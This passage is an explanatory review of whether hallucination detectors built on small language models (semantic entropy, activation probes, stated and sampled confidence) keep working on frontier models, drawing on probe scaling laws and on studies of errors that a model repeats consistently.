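# Do hallucination-detection signals found in small models transfer to frontier models?

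## What the detection signals are and what it means for them to transfer

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

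Hallucination detectors are meant to flag such answers automatically, usually without looking anything up. A detector computes a number, called the detection signal, from the model's outputs or internal workings, and this number should be higher when the answer is wrong. Researchers have developed most of these signals on fairly small models, which are cheap to run and open to inspection. The practical question is whether an operator can trust a detector that works on a model with 7 billion parameters when using it on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

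Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the standard measure of a model's size. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, more than eighty times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model in the question. Kalai and colleagues were already using it in May 2025. For the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a fair working figure is several hundred billion or more. Most frontier models are closed, and their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

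Frontier assistants differ from small base models in training as well as size. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It may include supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. If a detector developed on a small base model fails on a frontier assistant, either the difference in size or the post-training could be the cause.

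### Sample dispersion

Sample dispersion is how much a model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question repeatedly (ten times, for example) with some randomness in its choice of words. A model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday.

The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to get round this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a general detector. The method starts by sampling a set of answers, ten per question in most of the 2024 experiments. A second language model then compares the answers, reading each in the light of the question, and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.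 Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a group gives p(c), the share that belongs to meaning c, and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some closed models do not reveal the probabilities of their answers, and GPT-4 did not when Farquhar and colleagues tested it. For such cases they take p(c) to be simply the fraction of the sampled answers that fall in the group, and they report that this cruder version performs about as well.

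Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into three groups, with seven naming Canberra, two naming Sydney and one naming Melbourne. The groups' shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the sum, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. The entropy of ten answers can range from 0, when they are all identical, to 2.30 nats, when they all have different meanings.

Semantic entropy is 0 whether the sampled answers all name Canberra or all name Sydney. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call the second case a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning every time. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that semantic entropy does not help with such errors. They target a narrower class, which they call confabulations, of answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could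 have produced a different answer.

An example from Kuhn and colleagues' paper shows how much the grouping matters. A model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two lowers it to 0.33, which is a much better measure of how settled the model's answer is. But the grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 groupings by hand and found 93% to 95% of them right, depending on the dataset. Semantic entropy therefore relies on a second model to group the answers, and for the method to transfer,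 that model must also work on the answers a larger model writes.

### Probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates the probability that a statement the model has processed is true. Researchers hope that activations separate true statements from false ones even when the model's output does not.

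Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, were among the first to train a probe for this purpose. They needed statements known to be true or false, so they made most of them from tables of facts. For example, a row of the periodic table gives the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replacing the 1 with 34 from another row makes it false. Together with some scientific facts that ChatGPT supplied and people checked, this gave them 6,084 sentences on six topics. They fed each sentence to a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict the label from those activations. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not score well by memorising facts about the training topics. On two models of roughly 7 billion parameters, its average accuracy at the best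 layer was 71% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later probes are often even simpler. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The linear probe fit to a 7-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has 3,584 weights, one for each activation, so running it alongside the model adds almost no computation.

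A probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of labels, which may not be truth. If false sentences in the training data are longer or use certain words more often, the probe can learn those differences instead. Wu and Wei guard against this by building their data from pairs of sentences that share every word except the answer. One pair is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps".

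### Confidence and calibration

The third family of signals uses the model's confidence in its answer. There are several ways to get at it.

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, so the signal that takes the least computation to obtain is the probability of the tokens it chose. The raw probability is a poor guide to truth because it depends heavily on length and phrasing. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, their model assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than it assigned "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length but not the effect of phrasing.

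Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, presented an early systematic study of how well models can judge their own answers. In their main method, the model proposes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "True", called P(True), is its confidence. They also trained models to predict, before answering, their chance of getting the question right.

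Stated confidence is what a model writes, such as "80%", when asked how sure it is. Using it requires only the model's text output. Kadavath et al. (2022) cite Lin et al. (2022), who trained models to express their confidence in words on arithmetic problems.

Confidence can also come from repeated samples, which makes this family similar to sample dispersion. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence, which is 70% in the Canberra example.

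It is not obvious that signals based on several answers are enough better to justify the extra compute. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) compared how well several signals predicted which mathematics problems a 4-billion-parameter model could solve. They used macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy over five answers.

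A confidence, however it is obtained, is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Kadavath and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions by confidence into ten bins, with the same number of predictions in each, and averaging the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers across the bins. With only two bins, one at 90% confidence and 80% correct and the other at 60% confidence and 55% correct, the ECE would be 0.075. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated in the sampled sense on question answering, though reinforcement learning in post-training tends to worsen their calibration.

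### Scoring a detector

A detector only needs to rank wrong answers above right ones. Calibration matters if someone wants to read its scores as probabilities. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC reliably below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

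Farquhar and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged across 30 combinations of task and model, the AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Even semantic entropy, the best of the three, ranks a right answer as more suspicious than a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

A model's calibration does not determine its AUROC. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Findings about how calibration changes with model size therefore do not establish how detection changes with size.

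A high AUROC can also come from word patterns in the test data, so the data need checking. *FlashAttention with Statistics*, a 2026 paper on detectors that need little computation, tests this on HaluBench, a public set of supported and unsupported answers. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the answer, without the question or source text, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unfiltered set. Some papers instead use AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level equals the share of answers that are wrong, so it changes with the model's error rate.

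### Four things that might transfer

The claim that a signal found in small models transfers to large ones can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

In the least demanding sense, the recipe transfers if an operator can repeat the whole procedure on the new model and get a detector that works there too. For a probe, this means running labelled statements through the new model, recording its activations and training a new classifier. Wu and Wei assumed that each new model needs its own probe, and trained separate ones on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Refitting includes choosing the layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that on the same data the best layer was the 14th in a Llama model, the 16th in a Mistral model and the 18th in a Qwen model, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy needs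 no training, but it has settings. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a sampling temperature (the degree of randomness in the choice of words) of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details mattered little.

The alarm threshold is the score above which the operator treats an answer as suspect. AUROC doesn't depend on it, since AUROC measures only ranking. Suppose the threshold is set at 0.5 nats on a small model, and a larger model's answers agree more, so that its wrong answers typically score 0.3 and its right ones 0.1. The ranking is still as good, but the alarm rarely goes off. Azaria and Mitchell found a similar shift without changing models. When they moved their probe from sentences generated from tables to sentences the model itself had written, it rated most of them true. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy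 at the best layer from 64% to 71%. They chose the new threshold using a labelled portion of the model's own sentences, and *FlashAttention with Statistics* also sets its thresholds on held-out labelled answers. An operator who moves to a frontier model would need new labelled answers from that model.

A much stronger claim is that the trained detector itself transfers, with its weights unchanged. For probes this mostly fails because models differ in the number of activations per layer. Wu and Wei's probe for a 7-billion-parameter model expects 3,584 activations, while the two models that Azaria and Mitchell used have 4,096 per layer. Even when the numbers match, as they do between those two models, there is no reason to expect the hundredth activation to mean the same thing in both, because each model learned its own arrangement during training. It is more plausible that a probe would transfer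 from a base model to its post-trained version, since post-training starts from the base model's weights.

Finally, an operator might pass the frontier model's answer through a small open-weight model and apply the detector to the small model's activations, which requires no access to the frontier model's internals. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) did this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, using analyzers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and text from six models, including GPT-4. They argue that hallucination depends on how well an answer matches its source, whichever model wrote it. That is persuasive when there is a source document to compare with, as there was in their main test. Without one, the small model can rely only on facts it learned in training, and it has presumably learned fewer than the large model. Tan and colleagues tried this harder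 case, with 3-billion-parameter models reading a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions.

An outsider's access to a model determines which of the four signals they can test. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, separates detectors that need only the output text from those that also need token likelihoods. Probes also need the model's activations. Anyone who can query a closed model can sample it repeatedly or ask how confident it is, but usually only the company that owns the model can train a probe on it.

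Findings so far point towards three views. The first is that signals grow stronger with model size, as Wu and Wei found for probes, whose error falls steadily as the model grows. The second is that the errors that remain in larger models are harder to catch, because inconsistent errors become rarer with size while self-consistent ones do not, as Tan and colleagues report. The third is that no trend is reliable, so every detector needs a fresh test on the model it will monitor. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) gives this view some support, since three of six detectors ranked answers backwards on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

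## The case that signals grow stronger with model size

A probe can separate true statements from false ones only if the model's activations differ between the two, and they differ only where training has taught the model something relevant. A model with half a billion parameters has learned very little about which minor public figures served in which army, and no classifier trained on its activations can supply the missing facts. Larger models have learned more facts, so their activations should distinguish true from false on more statements. Larger models may also represent truth more uniformly across topics and phrasings, which would let a simple classifier find it with fewer labelled examples.

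If signals grow stronger with model size, cheap experiments on small models would give conservative estimates of how well the same kind of detector will work on frontier models. This prediction assumes that a new probe is trained for each model.

### The lowest error a probe can reach

The most direct evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who published their scaling laws in October 2026. Earlier probe studies had varied model size, model family, task, number of labels or type of probe, but none had varied all five together. The study used 20 base models from five open families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. The probes had six tasks, each with up to a million labelled examples. Two of the tasks were classifying statements as true or false and detecting when an assistant agrees with a false claim.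 The other four concerned policy violations and harmful requests, including requests hidden in jailbreak prompts or in data that an AI agent reads.

The truth task is the most relevant to hallucination. Wu and Wei took facts from a public knowledge base, covering 37 relations such as birthplace, spouse and record label, and made each false version by substituting an answer that is true of someone else. They sampled subjects from every level of fame so that celebrities would not dominate. They also kept the test relations out of the training data, so a probe trained on birthplaces and record labels might be tested on spouses.

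They trained two types of probe. The simpler one is a linear probe on a single layer at the last token. The other, CC++, uses every layer at every token and scores a text by its most suspicious stretch. They trained each probe three times, with different random draws, on between 32 and a million labels, and tested it on 36,000 examples.

Their measure is the probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With plenty of labels the error levels off at a floor, and the first law describes how that floor depends on model size:

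E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at one billion, and α sets how fast the error falls. For CC++ on the truth task, the seven Qwen2.5 models give A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. The formula predicts an error of 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.10, at 7 billion parameters and about 0.06 at 72 billion, which means the probe misorders about one pair in ten on the smaller model and one in seventeen on the larger. The measured errors ran from 0.18 at 0.5 billion to 0.056 at 72 billion, all within 0.012 of the curve. The error at 7 billion was slightly higher than predicted and no lower than 0.10.

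The same formula gives about 0.03 for a model with a trillion parameters, but such a model is fourteen times the size of the largest one in the data. The estimate also depends heavily on the model family, as the fitted constants for the truth task show.

| Family | Sizes tested (billions of parameters) | Error multiplier per doubling | Formula extended to a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 to 9 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
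| Gemma-4 | E2B to 31 | 0.79 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 | 0.86 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-3 | 7 and 32 | 0.89 | 0.046 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 to 14 | 0.93 | 0.052 |

The highest of these figures is more than six times the lowest, probably in part because some families come in few sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so a researcher who compares only two sizes could conclude that size has no effect or a large one. The estimate stabilised once the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 each span a factor of only about four, so their slopes are uncertain.

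The evidence that probe error falls as models grow is much stronger than the evidence for how much it falls. Error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both types of probe, with no sign of a plateau. Wu and Wei tried formulas that allow for a minimum error that remains however large the model gets, and the best fit on the truth task put that minimum at zero. These findings extend only to 72 billion parameters, and Wu and Wei note that linear probes on image models do level off.

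Another complication is that many of the largest models, including DeepSeek's and Llama 4, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. The Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Its probe error was 0.044, between the 0.028 that the family's curve gives for an ordinary model with 35 billion parameters and the 0.089 it gives for one with 3 billion. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model should therefore count as a smaller ordinary model, though Wu and Wei leave open how much smaller.

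### Fewer labels on larger models

The second law describes how the error falls towards the floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, the level of guessing. The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between 0.5 and the floor that remains. It shrinks as D grows, and faster when N is large. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B is 3,400. With 10,000 labels on the 7-billion-parameter model, D√N is about 26,500 and the fraction is 0.11, so the error is roughly 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.11, or 0.14. With the same 10,000 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, the fraction is 0.04 and the error is about 0.08.

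This law fits less closely than the first. Its predictions differ from the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03 on average and 0.115 at worst, and it needs an extra constant for the simple linear probe. The measurements show a strong but uneven trend.

| Qwen2.5 size (billions) | Labels to cover half the distance to the floor | Labels to bring the error down to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8,177 | not reached with a million |
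| 1.5 | 2,036 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 975 | 8,500 |
| 7 | 2,132 | 16,000 |
| 14 | 846 | 3,700 |
| 32 | 1,356 | 6,800 |
| 72 | 243 | 790 |

Probes on larger models need fewer labels despite having more weights, which is good evidence that larger models represent truth more cleanly. CC++ has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. More weights would normally require more labeled examples, yet the probe on the largest model needs about a thirtieth as many as the one on the smallest to reach the halfway point.

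The performance gap between the two types of probe also shrinks as models grow. With a million labels, CC++ beats the simple linear probe by 0.08 in AUROC on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest. A sophisticated detector can make up for some of a small model's shortcomings, but a large model has fewer of them. A method that wins by a wide margin on a small model may therefore have almost no advantage on a large one.

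Size may be a proxy for how much a model has learned. Wu and Wei also probed OLMo-3 at several points during its pre-training. With the parameter count fixed at 7 billion, the simple probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. An older family, Qwen1.5, had higher errors than every newer family at similar sizes. Frontier models are trained for longer as well as being larger, so on this evidence a formula based on parameters alone could overestimate the probe's error on them.

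### Forecasting the next model

Fitting known points is weak evidence for a law, so Wu and Wei tested whether the laws could predict results left out of the fit. They fitted the first law to the three or more smallest models of a family and predicted the floor for the next size up. Three families had enough sizes, which gave 72 predictions across the six tasks and two types of probe. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. When fitted to six Qwen2.5 sizes, the law came within 0.02 in 10 of 12 cases.

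Predicting the error to within 0.02 is less impressive when the measured error is only 0.06. Neighbouring sizes also differ little, so even a forecast of no change will often be close. Wu and Wei therefore counted how many predictions fell within a quarter of the measured error. Again, 72% of the law's predictions did, against 49% for the no-change forecast. The law was less accurate when labels were limited. Over the whole learning curve, from 32 labels to a million, only 47% of its predictions were within 0.02.

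A longer extrapolation, closer to the practical question, used only the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to predict the floors for the models with 32 and 72 billion. The predictions were within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, with a median error of 0.01. Assuming that the large models would do no better than the 3-billion-parameter one came within 0.02 in 23% of cases. Within one family, three models that fit on a single graphics card therefore gave a usable estimate for a model 24 times as large as the biggest of them.

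The laws are untested on dense (non-mixture) base models above 72 billion parameters because no usable family offers one. Only three families have four or more sizes, and the laws can't predict anything for a new family until a few of its models have been probed. The laws also come from base models, whereas a deployed monitor runs on a post-trained one, though post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 followed a similar curve at lower error. On one of the test relations, given names, a classifier that sees only the words reaches an AUROC of 0.85, presumably because "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Angelo" looks wrong even without any knowledge of the person. Finally, the statements come from a table of facts, so the laws describe how well a probe classifies sentences supplied to the model, which may differ from how well it detects the model's own mistakes.

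### Truth directions that survive a change of wording

If larger models represent truth more uniformly, a probe trained on one kind of sentence should work better on another kind as models grow. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this with negation. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and animal classes, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements, which reverse the true and false labels. A probe that detects truth should rate "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false, whereas one that only associates "Paris" with "France" will get the second sentence wrong.

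The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 2 13B, five with Llama 3.1 70B and all six with its post-trained version. Earlier researchers had blamed such failures on the probes. Bao and colleagues attribute them to the model, and they have a decent case, because four different types of probe gave nearly the same results from the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards. That fits the narrowing gap between simple and complex probes in the scaling-law data.

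The evidence that size itself matters is weaker. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on four topics, as many as the larger but older Llama 2 13B, so the newer generation's training seems to matter at least as much as parameter count. The threshold for success was also low, at any AUROC above 0.5. The result shows that the link between truth and wording becomes more consistent in more capable models, but gives little indication of how accurate a detector built on that link would be.

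Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, looked for a truth signal in a different part of the model, the block inside each layer that adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. For a small minority of these vectors, the multiplier tends to be highest when the input ends in the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their method, TruthV, uses 30 labelled questions to find the best of these vectors, then combines their votes on new questions.

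Averaged over ten datasets, TruthV's accuracy rose from 70.3% on Gemma 2 2B to 78.4% on Gemma 2 9B, and from 66.0% on Llama 2 7B to 70.2% on Llama 2 13B. Larger models are better at such questions anyway, but the accuracy of simply choosing the model's most probable answer rose by less than three points in each family, which suggests that the internal signal gained more than the output did. However, the tests stop at 13 billion parameters. TruthV also relies on comparing candidate answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues found that the multipliers for true and false answers overlap heavily once they pool different questions, so the method could not easily flag a single free-form answer as false.

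### Signals in a reasoning model's text

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which gives detectors new text to analyze. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) divide the number of words in this working that express doubt, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". Four expressions of doubt and one check give a ratio of 2. Their SelfDoubt score combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence, after putting both on a common scale.

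They tested SelfDoubt on seven models, including four open-weight models whose full reasoning they could collect. The table gives the AUROC of SelfDoubt, its two ingredients, and semantic entropy over ten samples, each averaged over three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Signal | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDoubt | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
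| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Doubt-to-checking ratio | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

SelfDoubt never gets worse as model size increases, but the improvement comes almost entirely from stated confidence, which gets much better with size. This gives the optimistic view only limited support, because the two other signals changed little across the same models and questions. The ratio of doubt to checking is about as informative at 4 billion parameters as at 120 billion, and on the smallest model it does slightly better alone than combined with stated confidence. Semantic entropy shows no clear gain beyond 20 billion parameters.

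The comparison covers only two model sizes in each of two families, and each average is based on at most 800 questions. Pandey and colleagues add that training or prompting a model to avoid hedging words could distort the ratio, and that they have not tested free-form answers.

### Confidence in larger models

The idea that larger models are better judges of their own answers predates the work on probes and reasoning text. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests how confidence holds up when a question is reworded, cites repeated findings that larger models are better calibrated. It adds that such work, including the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, often considered only one kind of confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidence became better calibrated, and better at predicting failures, as models grew more capable, but the models were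 still badly overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five.

The broadest comparison so far is *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. The models whose sizes are known range from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The study compared token probabilities, stated confidence, and a second model's assessment of how much the answer hedged, but not probes or semantic entropy.

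Larger models were generally better calibrated and better at separating wrong answers from right ones. The cleanest evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where training was similar across sizes. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models often separated wrong answers from right ones little better than chance, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did consistently better. The gains flattened, though, and the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a similar advantage for the larger model within families of closed models.

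With hedging language, the trend in AUROC partly reversed, and small models appeared to do better. Tao and colleagues traced this to a measurement artifact. Small models often ignored formatting instructions or left out any expression of doubt. The second model rated those muddled responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The detector was therefore picking up failures to follow instructions, which become rarer as models improve. Such a signal would look strong in a small-model study but weaken on a frontier model, the opposite of what the optimistic view predicts.

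Calibration can also improve without helping a detector. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined why calibration improves with size in small open-weight models. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both question sets, and accuracy rose towards that range as size increased. If a model always gives 90% confidence and is right half the time, its calibration error is 0.40. If a larger version also always gives 90% and is right 85% of the time, the error drops to 0.05, but the AUROC stays at 0.5.

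Studies that directly measure ranking are divided. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five model configurations on three datasets, using nine ways of scoring a model's evaluation of its own answers. Accuracy rose with size, but the scores' ability to rank answers stayed within a narrow range. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found a mild improvement with size, though it was often inconsistent across models and methods. These results are hard to reconcile fully with the clear gains in Qwen3, but part of the explanation may be that the largest gains there came from moving past models too small to follow the instructions.

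The rate of improvement also varies with the measure. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared the randomness of text generated by base models with how well those models predict human-written text, two quantities that should match. The mismatch shrank with an exponent of only about 0.10, so halving it would take roughly a thousandfold increase in scale. Under the Qwen2.5 truth law, whose exponent is 0.22, halving the probe error would take a model 23 times as large.

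Accuracy and useful confidence did not always rise together among the largest models Tao and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 were among the most accurate, yet their word probabilities were poor predictors of their errors. Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode was about 15 points less accurate than GPT-4.1 but had some of the best results on all three kinds of confidence. Across the 80 models, the AUROC for hedging language was on average more than 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law, history and other subjects that depend on recalling facts, where hallucination is the main concern.

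## The case that the errors of larger models are harder to detect

As a language model grows, it makes fewer mistakes, and the ones that disappear tend to be the easiest to detect. A small model gets many questions wrong because it has learned little about the subject. Its guesses vary between attempts, so a detector that looks for variation or low confidence catches them. A larger model trained on more text learns many of the missing facts, so these errors become rare. Other errors come from falsehoods learned in training, such as popular misconceptions. The model gives the same wrong answer each time with high confidence, and a larger model may learn the misconception just as well. On this view, a detector that does well on a small model will do worse on a frontier model because few of the easily detected errors remain.

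### Errors that a model repeats every time

The main evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors separately in nine post-trained models. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). For each question, they first had the model generate an answer by always picking the most probable token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classified the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

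Inconsistent errors fell steeply with size in both families, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

The count of self-consistent errors could stay steady even if larger models correct old ones, as long as inconsistent errors become self-consistent at about the same rate. If larger models' answers vary less in general, a large model may repeat one wrong answer to a question that a small model gets wrong in three different ways. Self-consistency is also a matter of degree. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of meeting the cut-off by giving it in all 15 samples, and at 99% the chance is 86%.

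Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
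| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because such errors have entropy at or near zero. A correct answer that varies even slightly looks more suspicious than the error, so the AUROC can drop below 0.5. Individual results ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

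The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that these detectors fail. All of them do worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes still rank three-quarters or more of the pairs correctly. The activations therefore contain a usable signal even when the model's wrong answers are consistent, and Tan and colleagues got a stronger signal by adding a second model's activations.

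Tan and colleagues counted errors in models of up to 72 billion parameters but tested detectors only up to 14 billion. Qwen2.5 is the only family with two sizes in the detector tests, and its results are mixed. On self-consistent errors in SciQ, the AUROC of the probe trained on the same questions fell from 0.83 at 7 billion parameters to 0.75 at 14 billion, while that of token probability rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The study makes a good case that self-consistent errors are a larger share of a large model's errors, but it doesn't establish whether they are harder to detect in a 72-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one.

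### How the mix of errors changes a detector's score

The changing mix of the two kinds of error matters even if each kind stays as easy to catch as before. AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones in pairs, so a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two kinds, weighted by the number of errors of each kind.

Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors on a test, and a large model makes 5 and 10. A detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on inconsistent errors and 0.5 on self-consistent ones, for both models. Its overall AUROC is then

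small model: (30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.80

large model: (5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.63

The detector and its performance on each kind of error are unchanged, but a developer who validated it on the small model would expect 0.80 and get 0.63.

The change in the mix of errors affects some detectors more than others. With the averages for the probe trained on the same questions, 0.91 and 0.81, the overall figure falls only from 0.885 to 0.843. This may explain part of the disagreement about whether signals strengthen or weaken as models grow. The best evidence that they strengthen comes from probes, which lose little accuracy when the mix changes, while the best evidence that they weaken concerns sample dispersion, which loses a lot. If a probe also improves with model size, as Wu and Wei's did, that improvement could more than offset the loss.

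A falling AUROC also doesn't mean that more errors get past the detector. Suppose the detector catches 80% of inconsistent errors and no self-consistent ones. On the small model it catches 24 of the 40 errors and misses 16. On the large model it catches 4 of the 15 and misses 11. The share it catches drops from 60% to 27%, yet users of the large model encounter fewer undetected errors. But if the number of self-consistent errors stays at 10 as models grow, the detector will always miss at least 10.

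### Where confident errors come from

Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes spurious correlations as a cause. These are associations in the training text that often lead to the right answer but have no necessary connection with it. For example, surnames ending in "kov" often go with a Russian birthplace, so a model may confidently name a Russian city as the birthplace of someone with such a surname who was born elsewhere.

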